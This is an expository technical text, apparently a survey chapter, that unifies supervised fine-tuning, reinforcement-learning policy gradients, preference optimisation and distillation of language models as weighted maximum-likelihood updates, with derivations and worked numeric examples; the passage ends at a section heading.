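# Supervised fine-tuning, policy gradients and distillation as weighted maximum likelihood

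## Contexts, labels and likelihood in language model training

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train the network on a large corpus, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model continues text in the manner of its corpus but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant or a problem solver. Post-training has three main families of methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more probable. Distillation transfers the behaviour of a teacher model to a student model. Papers often treat these as separate problems and describe them in different terms, but all three raise or lower the log-probability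 of tokens or responses, and a weight determines by how much.

### Next-token prediction

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the model, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of the response is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

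Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The factorisation is exact by the chain rule of probability. If the model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the response has probability 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a method that changes the log-probability of a response also changes the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The prompt plus the tokens produced so far is the *context*, $c_t = (x, y_{<t})$, which many papers call the state or the prefix. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Each sampled token therefore becomes part of the answer and affects the probabilities of every later token. Take the question "What is 5 + 2 × 3?", whose answer is 11. Once a model has written "5 + 2 = 7", the likely continuation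 is "7 × 3 = 21", which gives the wrong answer even though the multiplication is correct. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) makes the related point that training a model to predict a number after sound reasoning is a different update from training it to predict the same number after inconsistent reasoning, because the two updates change the model's behaviour in different contexts.

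The *context distribution* is how often each context appears in training. It depends on the prompts and on the source of the preceding tokens. The distribution is fixed if those tokens come from a fixed dataset, but if the model generates them, every update to its parameters also changes which contexts it will reach next.

### Three ways to train on one question

In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a solution, for instance "2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11". At each position, the training program raises the log-probability of the solution's token. That token is the *label*, meaning the token whose likelihood the update changes. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a one-hot distribution, with probability one on the written token and zero on all others. The written solution also supplies the contexts, regardless of what the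 model would have written. Every response token has a label, so the supervision is dense, but the model isn't trained to continue from a mistake such as "5 + 2 = 7" unless the data includes that mistake.

Reinforcement learning needs no written solution. The model samples responses, called *rollouts*, and a separate procedure scores them. This may be a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences between responses, or, where answers are checkable, a verifier. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference. A rollout that ends in the correct answer, 11, earns a reward of 1, and one that ends in 21 earns 0. Training then uses the model's own tokens as labels and raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its reward. Often the trainer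 first subtracts a reference value, the *baseline*, from the reward. The result is called the *advantage*, and it can give a wrong rollout a negative weight. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a wrong answer of 21 to show how sparse this feedback is. The reward marks the answer as wrong but does not distinguish a mistake in the order of operations from a slip in the arithmetic.

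Distillation uses a teacher model that can already solve such questions. In the simplest form, the teacher writes solutions and the student fine-tunes on them. If the trainer also has access to the teacher's probabilities, the label can be the whole distribution over the next token, which also carries information about the alternatives. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the rollout and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines illustrated this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small student answered as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases leading the student astray. The wrong final answer was not penalized, because it was predictable from what the student had already written. A rollout that goes from "5 + 2 = 7" to 21 could be penalized in the same way.

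Training is *on-policy* when the current model produces the contexts and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, including an older copy of the same model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that if a teacher scores an old rollout again, the contexts remain stale even though the judgements are new. The survey reserves *offline* for learning from a fixed collection, regardless of its source. Thinking Machines compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are excellent, but a novice will seldom reach those positions, and early mistakes can compound.

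### Maximum likelihood and the score

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. In the notation of Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, prompts come from a distribution $\rho$ and responses from a distribution $\mu$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

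The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the distribution in its subscript. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise this loss, on different data.

The *score* is the gradient of a log-probability with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely. Maximum likelihood moves the parameters along the average score of the training data. The *weight* is the number that multiplies a score before the trainer adds it to the update. A positive weight makes the label more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

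For example, suppose the student is about to give its answer and has only three candidate tokens: 11 with probability 0.5, 21 with probability 0.3 and 13 with probability 0.2. The network computes these probabilities from one adjustable number per token, the logit, by exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one. The score with respect to the label's own logit is one minus the label's probability, and the score with respect to any other token's logit is minus that token's probability.

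| Label | Probability of the label | Score, logit of 11 | Score, logit of 21 | Score, logit of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 21 | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| 13 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average under the model | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row hold for any smooth model. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, give the proof for continuous variables; for tokens it reads

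$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses the derivative of the logarithm. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of a sum that always equals one, so the result is zero. The argument works for whole responses and for the next token in a single context. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) uses the next-token form.

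Because the average score is zero under the model's own distribution, raising the log-probability of all the model's own samples equally does not change the model on average, though any finite batch will move it randomly. To get a systematic change, the trainer must either take labels from another distribution, as supervised fine-tuning does, or give the model's own samples unequal weights, as reinforcement learning does. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average update unchanged, because it only subtracts a constant multiple of the average score, which is zero.

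### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide, and it depends on the order in which one takes them. For a teacher $p$ and a student $\pi_\theta$ in a context $c$, with $a$ running over possible next tokens, the two directions are

$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)},$$

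$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)}.$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, and reverse KL averages over the student's. If the teacher gives the tokens 11, 21 and 13 probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, its forward KL with the student in the table is about 0.37 nats and its reverse KL is about 0.52 nats.

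Minimising forward KL is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The divergence is the sum of a term that depends only on the teacher, which training cannot affect, and the term $-\sum_a p(a \mid c)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$, which is the loss for fitting the teacher's tokens. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient. Song and Zheng show this for a teacher's next-token probabilities, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show it for pretraining, where the corpus takes the place of the teacher.

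Reverse KL behaves differently, because the student appears both inside the logarithm and in the average. Differentiating the logarithm yields only the average score, which is zero. What survives is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\right].$$

To reduce the divergence, the trainer samples a token from the student and weights it by $\log p(a \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$. In the example, the weight is +0.59 for 11, −1.79 for 21 and −1.39 for 13. The update has the same form as one in reinforcement learning, with the log-ratio as the reward.

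If the student is flexible enough to match the teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum. Otherwise, their optima differ. Song and Zheng fit a single bell curve to a teacher distribution with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL gives a wide curve that covers both peaks and the gap between them, while minimizing reverse KL gives a curve concentrated on one peak.

The direction of the divergence does not determine which contexts to use. Each formula above applies to a single context, and a trainer can average either formula over contexts written by the teacher or by the student. A divergence over whole responses leaves no such choice, because the distribution that supplies the tokens also supplies the contexts. "Reverse KL" in a paper can therefore mean a token-level or a sequence-level quantity, and the two have different gradients.

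### Bias and variance

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training relies on estimates from a few samples. Let $\hat g$ estimate the gradient of an objective $J$. Its *bias* is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \nabla_\theta J$, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many such estimates. Its *variance*, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2$, measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimates because they support guarantees that training converges, and low-variance estimates because they allow larger steps.

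Suppose the objective in the example with three candidate answers is expected reward under the verifier. The student succeeds with probability 0.5, and the derivative of that probability with respect to the logit of 11 is 0.25. An estimate from one sampled answer multiplies reward by score, which gives 0.5 when the sample is 11 and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, but each value is off by 0.25, so its variance is 0.0625. Averaging over $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$. Supervised fine-tuning on the label 11 gives 0.5 every time. This is the exact gradient of the log-likelihood of that demonstration, and it has no variance in this context. As an estimate of the gradient of expected reward, however, it is biased, because it is twice the true value. Bias is defined only relative to an objective, so the term means little in a paper that does not state one.

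The usual implementation of on-policy distillation weights each token by its own log-ratio and ignores the token's effect on later contexts. Fu and colleagues call this estimate biased relative to reverse KL over whole responses, and show that it has a tighter variance bound. It is unbiased relative to the sum of token-level divergences with the student's contexts held fixed.

A correct estimate of a quantity can also yield a wrong estimate of its gradient. As *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the log-ratio on one token sampled from the student is an unbiased estimate of the token-level reverse KL. But if a trainer puts that log-ratio into the loss and differentiates it, the result is the bare score, which averages to zero, so the term does not move the student toward the teacher on average. A *stop-gradient* fixes this by making the program treat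 the log-ratio as a constant that weights the score. Shah and colleagues examined the same error in reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point. They trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and found that training became unstable at several penalty strengths when the log-ratio was in the loss, but was stable when it was in the reward, where it acts as a weight.

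### Three questions for every method

A method's name usually combines several choices that can be made separately. Nie separates the source of the contexts from the source of the training signal: a teacher scoring its own solutions gives the student something to imitate, while the same teacher scoring the student's attempts corrects them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same division, with the student determining where supervision applies and the teacher supplying the target probabilities. This division doesn't settle whether the teacher supplies the label or only the weight. When the student samples "21" and the teacher's log-ratio multiplies that token's score, the label is the student's own token and the teacher sets only the weight. When the student instead fits the teacher's full distribution in that context by forward KL, the teacher supplies the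 label. A comparison of methods therefore needs to specify who produces the contexts, who produces the labels, and what sets the weights.

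## Writing the three methods in one formula

At any moment in training, the methods in all three families change the parameters in a direction of the form

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,w(c, a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\,\big].$$

Here $d$ is the context distribution, $\mu$ is the label source and $w$ is the weight. The trainer adds a small multiple of $g$ to the parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a mathematical language model, gives an early version of this formula for language models. Its "gradient coefficient" is $w$, and its "data source" covers both $d$ and $\mu$, since one response supplies both the contexts and the labels.

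The formula gives a direction, $g$, which need not be the gradient of any fixed loss. In fine-tuning, $d$, $\mu$ and $w$ do not depend on the parameters, so $g$ is the gradient of the same loss throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the contexts and labels, so the formula stays exact only if the trainer draws new ones after each update. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) uses a similar form for a single context, with a stop-gradient on the product of the label's probability and its weight. The paper calls this a gradient surrogate, meaning that it reproduces the gradient at the current parameters but not necessarily the value of the objective.

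### Fine-tuning and REINFORCE

For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and written responses, fine-tuning climbs the average log-likelihood:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t 1\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\Big].$$

The gradient moves inside the average because the dataset does not depend on the parameters. The dataset supplies contexts and labels, and every weight is 1. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the supervised fine-tuning loss as a cross-entropy between the model and a one-hot target. A trainer can then replace the target with a softer distribution without changing the rest of the expression.

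REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. Its objective is the expected reward $R(x,y)$ of the model's own responses. Because the distribution of responses now depends on the parameters, the gradient cannot simply move inside the average. For one prompt,

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) &= \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
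&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the reward of a given response does not change with the parameters. The second multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient of a probability into a probability times a score. The third writes the response's score as a sum over tokens. The contexts and labels come from the model, and every token of a rollout has the same weight, the reward of the whole response. Subtracting a baseline replaces $R$ with the advantage and leaves the average gradient unchanged. The derivation needs no separate term for a token's effect on later contexts, because the probability of the whole response already includes the probability of every later token.

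Both derivations sum the scores of a response's tokens. *DeepSeekMath* divides each sum by the response's length, which adds another weight. With this division, if two responses have equal rewards, a token in a 100-token response counts a tenth as much as a token in a 10-token response.

### Distillation in both directions

Recall that forward KL has the same gradient as maximum likelihood on the teacher's tokens, and that reverse KL weights the student's own tokens by a log-ratio. In a single context, with a teacher $p$ that does not depend on the student's parameters, the directions that reduce the two divergences are

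$$\begin{aligned}
-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[1\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\big], \\
-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) &= \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\log p(a \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

Under forward KL, the teacher supplies the labels and the weight is 1, as in fine-tuning. Under reverse KL, the student supplies the labels and the teacher affects only the weight. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) states both results as a single proposition.

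Zhao and colleagues also use the chain rule to split the divergences over whole responses. Forward KL over responses is the sum of the token-level forward KLs in contexts that the teacher writes. Those contexts are independent of the student, so the token-level formula gives the exact gradient of the whole. Reverse KL over responses is the sum of token-level reverse KLs in contexts that the student writes, and these do change with its parameters. The exact gradient then gives the token at position $t$ the weight

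$$\sum_{k \ge t}\big[\log p(y_k \mid c_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)\big],$$

which includes the log-ratios of all later tokens. The usual implementation of on-policy distillation keeps only the term $k = t$.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, with extra feedback in its prompt. *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) uses feedback such as the runtime error that a program produced. The weight of a token is its log-probability with the feedback in the prompt minus its log-probability without it.

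### Preference pairs and the table of methods

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. It assigns each response an implicit reward $\hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near it. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the update for one pair is

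$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The two responses have equal and opposite weights, which are larger when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards are initially zero and the weights are +0.05 and −0.05. The weights grow to ±0.088 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and shrink to ±0.012 if the preferred response's is higher by 2. Lambert points out that the trainer can compute this gradient exactly, without fitting a reward model or sampling responses to score. Where the two responses share their opening words, they have the same contexts and labels, so their contributions cancel and learning starts at the first token that differs.

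The table also includes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the trainer samples responses from a model, discards those that fail a check and fine-tunes on the rest.

| Method | Context source | Label source | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset | Dataset | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Current model or an earlier copy | The same rollout | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
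| REINFORCE | Current model | The same rollout | Reward or advantage |
| Forward-KL distillation | Usually the teacher, sometimes the student | Teacher | 1 |
| Reverse-KL distillation | Usually the student, sometimes the teacher | Student | $\log p - \log \pi_\theta$ |
| DPO | Stored pairs | Stored pairs | $+\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ for the preferred response, $-\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ for the rejected one |

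### Three answers in one context

Suppose that in some fixed context the model gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The verifier rewards only B, with a reward of 1. The teacher's probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Let $v(a) = \mu(a)\,w(a)$ be the probability of a label times its weight. The score of a label with respect to the logits is a one-hot vector minus the model's probabilities, so the expected update to the logit of $a$ is

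$$v(a) - \pi_\theta(a)\sum_b v(b).$$

| Method | $v$ for A, B, C | Direction for the logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on B | 0, 1, 0 | −0.7, 0.8, −0.1 |
| Expected policy gradient | 0, 0.2, 0 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 |
| Forward KL | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| Reverse KL | −1.36, 0.28, 0 | −0.60, 0.49, 0.11 |

Fine-tuning raises the logit of B by 0.8, which is one minus B's current probability. It lowers the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's logit falls seven times as much as C's.

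The policy gradient points in the same direction as the fine-tuning update but is a fifth as long, because the model samples B one time in five and, without a baseline, a sampled A or C earns no reward and causes no change. If the model gave B a probability of 0.002, the policy gradient would be 1/500 as long as the fine-tuning update. Dividing the policy gradient by the success probability would make the two equal. A baseline of 0.2 changes the weights to −0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.2 for C. Every sample then moves the logits, but the average update is still −0.14 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.02 for C.

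Under forward KL, the update direction for the logits is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's. The logit of C does not change because both models already give C the same probability. As training continues, the student's probability of B converges to the teacher's 0.8, whereas fine-tuning on B alone would keep pushing it toward 1.

Reverse KL gives A a weight of −1.95, B a weight of +1.39 and C a weight of zero. The average weight over the student's own samples is −1.08. C's weight is above this average, so its logit rises by 0.11 even though teacher and student agree on its probability. B's logit rises less than under forward KL because the student seldom samples B.

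Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For a small enough step, the probability of C rises in all four cases, even under fine-tuning, because A has most of the probability and its logit falls much further than C's.

### One update, many decompositions

The update depends on the label source and the weight only through their product $v$. For any other distribution $\nu$ that can produce the same labels,

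$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[w(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \nu}\left[\frac{\mu(a)}{\nu(a)}\,w(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right].$$

In the example, a trainer could sample from the model and give B a weight of 5 and the other tokens a weight of zero. The average update would be the same as fine-tuning on B, which is why some papers interpret fine-tuning as a kind of reinforcement learning. To minimize forward KL using the student's tokens, the trainer would use weights of 0.14 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. To minimize reverse KL using the teacher's tokens, the weights would be −13.6, 0.35 and 0. In each case, changing the source of the tokens leaves the average update the same, but single-sample updates vary around it very differently. Even $v$ is not unique, because the average score is zero and so adding a multiple of the model's probabilities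 to $v$ doesn't change the average update. Who produces the labels is therefore a feature of the training procedure, and several procedures can give the same expected update.

Zhu and colleagues use this freedom in *Hybrid Policy Distillation* to write fine-tuning and distillation as one reweighted log-likelihood. Their weight is 1 on the written token for fine-tuning, $p(a \mid c)$ for forward KL and $\log p(a \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ for reverse KL. The forward-KL weight differs from the 1 in the table above because it suits a sum in which each vocabulary token appears once. If a trainer sampled tokens from the teacher and also multiplied by $p$, it would count the teacher's probabilities twice. In the example, the direction would change from −0.6, 0.6 and 0 to −0.45, 0.51 and −0.06.

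Their own method uses two labels in each context of a fixed dataset: the written token, and a different token sampled from the student, whose weight can only be negative or zero. Both weights use the log-ratio multiplied by the student's probability. Suppose B is the written token and the student samples A. The scaled log-ratios are 0.28 for B and −1.36 for A. Because the student gives B less probability than the teacher does, and A more, B's weight is twice its teacher probability plus 0.28, or 1.88, and A's weight is −1.36. The logits of A, B and C then move by −1.72, 1.77 and −0.05. A negative weight on A alone would have raised the logits of B and C in the ratio of their current probabilities, two to one. With the positive weight on B, most of the probability that A loses goes to B.

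### Labels become contexts

Moving factors between the label source and the weight is harmless within one context but not across a whole response, because in ordinary sampling the token that serves as a label at one position also becomes part of the next context. Suppose the token in the example above is the first in a longer response. If the student generates the responses, 70 per cent continue from A and 20 per cent from B. If the teacher generates them, 10 per cent continue from A and 80 per cent from B. Replacing the student's tokens with the teacher's therefore changes the labels at the first position and also quadruples the amount of training in contexts that begin with B.

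Reweighting the first token does not undo this. A trainer who wants the student's contexts but has only the teacher's responses must weight each context by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. This ratio is a product with one factor for each preceding token, and the correction fails for contexts the teacher never produces. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* makes the same point about fine-tuning, where one can rewrite the average over the next token as an average over the model's own tokens, but the contexts still come from the demonstrations.

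The trainer can also break the link on purpose, by letting one model continue the text while another supplies the label. The contexts can come from the teacher or the student, and the token-level KL can be forward or reverse, which gives four methods. Zhao and colleagues match these to familiar kinds of training. Teacher contexts with forward KL give fine-tuning on soft labels, and student contexts with reverse KL give on-policy distillation. Student contexts with forward KL correspond to DAgger, a method from robotics and control in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. Teacher contexts with reverse KL resemble offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of behaviour. In the DAgger-like case, the teacher's label for the first token is mostly B, but 70 per cent of responses still continue from A because the student's token enters the text.

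### From REINFORCE to reward-weighted regression

Weighted log-likelihood is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose units give random outputs. After each trial the environment returns a single number $r$, and each parameter $\omega$ changes by

$$\Delta \omega = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial \omega},$$

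where $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $b$ a baseline and $g$ the probability of the unit's output. Williams called the last factor the characteristic eligibility; it is the score. The main theorem concerns the average change. If the baseline does not depend on the output and all parameters share one learning rate, that average equals $\alpha$ times the gradient of expected reward. Williams also gave a version for episodes with a single reward at the end, in which the reward multiplies the sum of the eligibilities over all time steps. With tokens as time steps, this is the last line of the REINFORCE derivation above. The analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline over another.

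Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at weighted likelihood through expectation-maximisation rather than gradient ascent. Expectation-maximisation is a statistical method from 1977 that alternates between computing weights for the data and maximising a weighted likelihood. They mapped the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989, onto this method and proved that, under certain conditions, the rule always increases the average return, even when it makes large changes to the parameters.

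*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) generalised this framework to teach simulated robot arms to follow a path. Its algorithm first weights each sampled action in proportion to the action's probability times a positive transformation of its reward. It then chooses the parameters that maximise the weighted sum of log-probabilities. If the rewards in the three-answer example are 1 for B and 0.1 for A and C, a model free to choose any three probabilities would move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C to 0.25, 0.71 and 0.04 in one round. Its expected reward would rise from 0.28 to 0.74.

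The first gradient step of that maximisation is the policy gradient divided by the expected reward. The methods then diverge. REINFORCE draws new samples, while reward-weighted regression keeps its samples and weights until the weighted likelihood reaches its maximum. The proof that reward-weighted regression guarantees improvement requires weights that are never negative, so a bad action loses probability only because better ones gain it. Peters and Schaal also treat the distribution of states as fixed, which suits problems where each action earns its reward immediately. A language model meets that condition if the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, but not if every token is an action, since earlier tokens determine which contexts come later.

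Recent work restates the idea for language models. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe a scheme in which the trainer samples several answers to a question, computes a weight for each from the verifier's verdicts and makes a supervised update with those weights. They add that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no choice of weights will help. *Advantages and Where to Find (Divergences over) Them*, an online note, likewise describes the policy gradient as regression on reweighted samples from the model. Its derivations draw labels from the data for maximum likelihood and from the model for policy gradients. Its conclusion that maximum likelihood, distillation and reinforcement learning differ only in their advantage therefore holds only if the advantage includes the ratio between those two distributions.

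Other work optimises the weights. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) multiplies each token's contribution to on-policy distillation by a real-valued weight, which can strengthen, suppress or reverse it. To choose the weights, the method simulates one update of the student and differentiates the resulting reward with respect to each weight. The sampled contexts stay fixed.

### The estimator of Lv and colleagues

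Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, propose a formula with four interchangeable parts:

$$\mathrm{grad} = \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta.$$

Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the weight in the common formula is $w = \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}\,\hat A\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

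The stabilisation mask $\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}$ is 1 or 0. It comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates. PPO ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favours. Suppose the limit is a 20 per cent change, and B has a positive advantage and had probability 0.20 when the model wrote the rollout. If B's probability is now 0.22, its weight is 1.1 times the advantage. If it is now 0.26, the change exceeds the limit and the weight is zero.

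The denominator $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rescales each token. PPO uses the older model that generated the rollout, REINFORCE and fine-tuning use the current model, and several methods that learn from stored demonstrations set the denominator to 1. The advantage estimate $\hat A$ is 1 for fine-tuning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, $\hat A$ is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, $\hat A$ is about +1.73 for each correct one and −0.58 for each wrong one. The likelihood gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is the same for every method.

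Lv and colleagues derive the estimator from one objective, expected reward minus $\mu$ times the forward KL from a demonstrator $\pi_\beta$ to the model, where $\mu$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient is a REINFORCE term, averaged over the model's responses, plus a fine-tuning term, averaged over the demonstrator's. They then write both terms as an average over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This completes the formula, in which dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ corrects for sampling the responses from it.

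The four-part version omits the average, and with it the sampling distribution. In Lv and colleagues' table of methods, fine-tuning has $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_\theta$ and an advantage of 1. REINFORCE has the same denominator and an advantage of 1 for a correct response, so for such a response the two entries differ only in its source, which the formula omits. Averaging the fine-tuning entry over $\pi_\theta$, the distribution in its denominator, would give the average score, which is zero. Lv and colleagues say that their reference policy is distinct from the policy that produced the rollouts, and they list the choice of data source as a separate step in training, but a reader cannot compute the expected update from the four parts alone.

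If the denominator is set to 1, a demonstration of B in the three-answer example has a weight of 0.2, and the update equals the expected policy gradient. This match depends on the dataset, because the policy gradient sums $R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)$ over all possible answers, counting each once. If the verifier also accepted C and the dataset held nine demonstrations of B for every one of C, the update would favour B even though the reward does not. Lv and colleagues state the necessary assumption, that the data cover all possible responses evenly, and acknowledge that real datasets are too limited to satisfy it.

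They also infer from the shared objective that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not intrinsically conflict, and built a training algorithm that switches between the two. The derivation shows that one loss can contain both terms, but not that the terms agree. If a demonstrator wrote A while the verifier rewarded only B, fine-tuning would move the three logits by 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and the policy gradient would move them by −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02. A small step to improve either objective would then make the other worse.

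## When reinforcement learning is maximum likelihood

Papers that equate reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood make two different claims. The narrower claim is that one policy-gradient step equals one step of weighted maximum likelihood. The derivation of REINFORCE proves this by showing that, for a fixed batch of rollouts and rewards, the gradient of the reward-weighted log-likelihood is the policy-gradient estimate. The broader claim is that a whole run of reinforcement learning maximises a likelihood, as fine-tuning does. This needs a separate argument, because the data for each step come from a model that the previous step has changed. Such an argument exists when rewards are 0 or 1, and it leads to an algorithm that differs from REINFORCE only in one divisor.

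### The moving target

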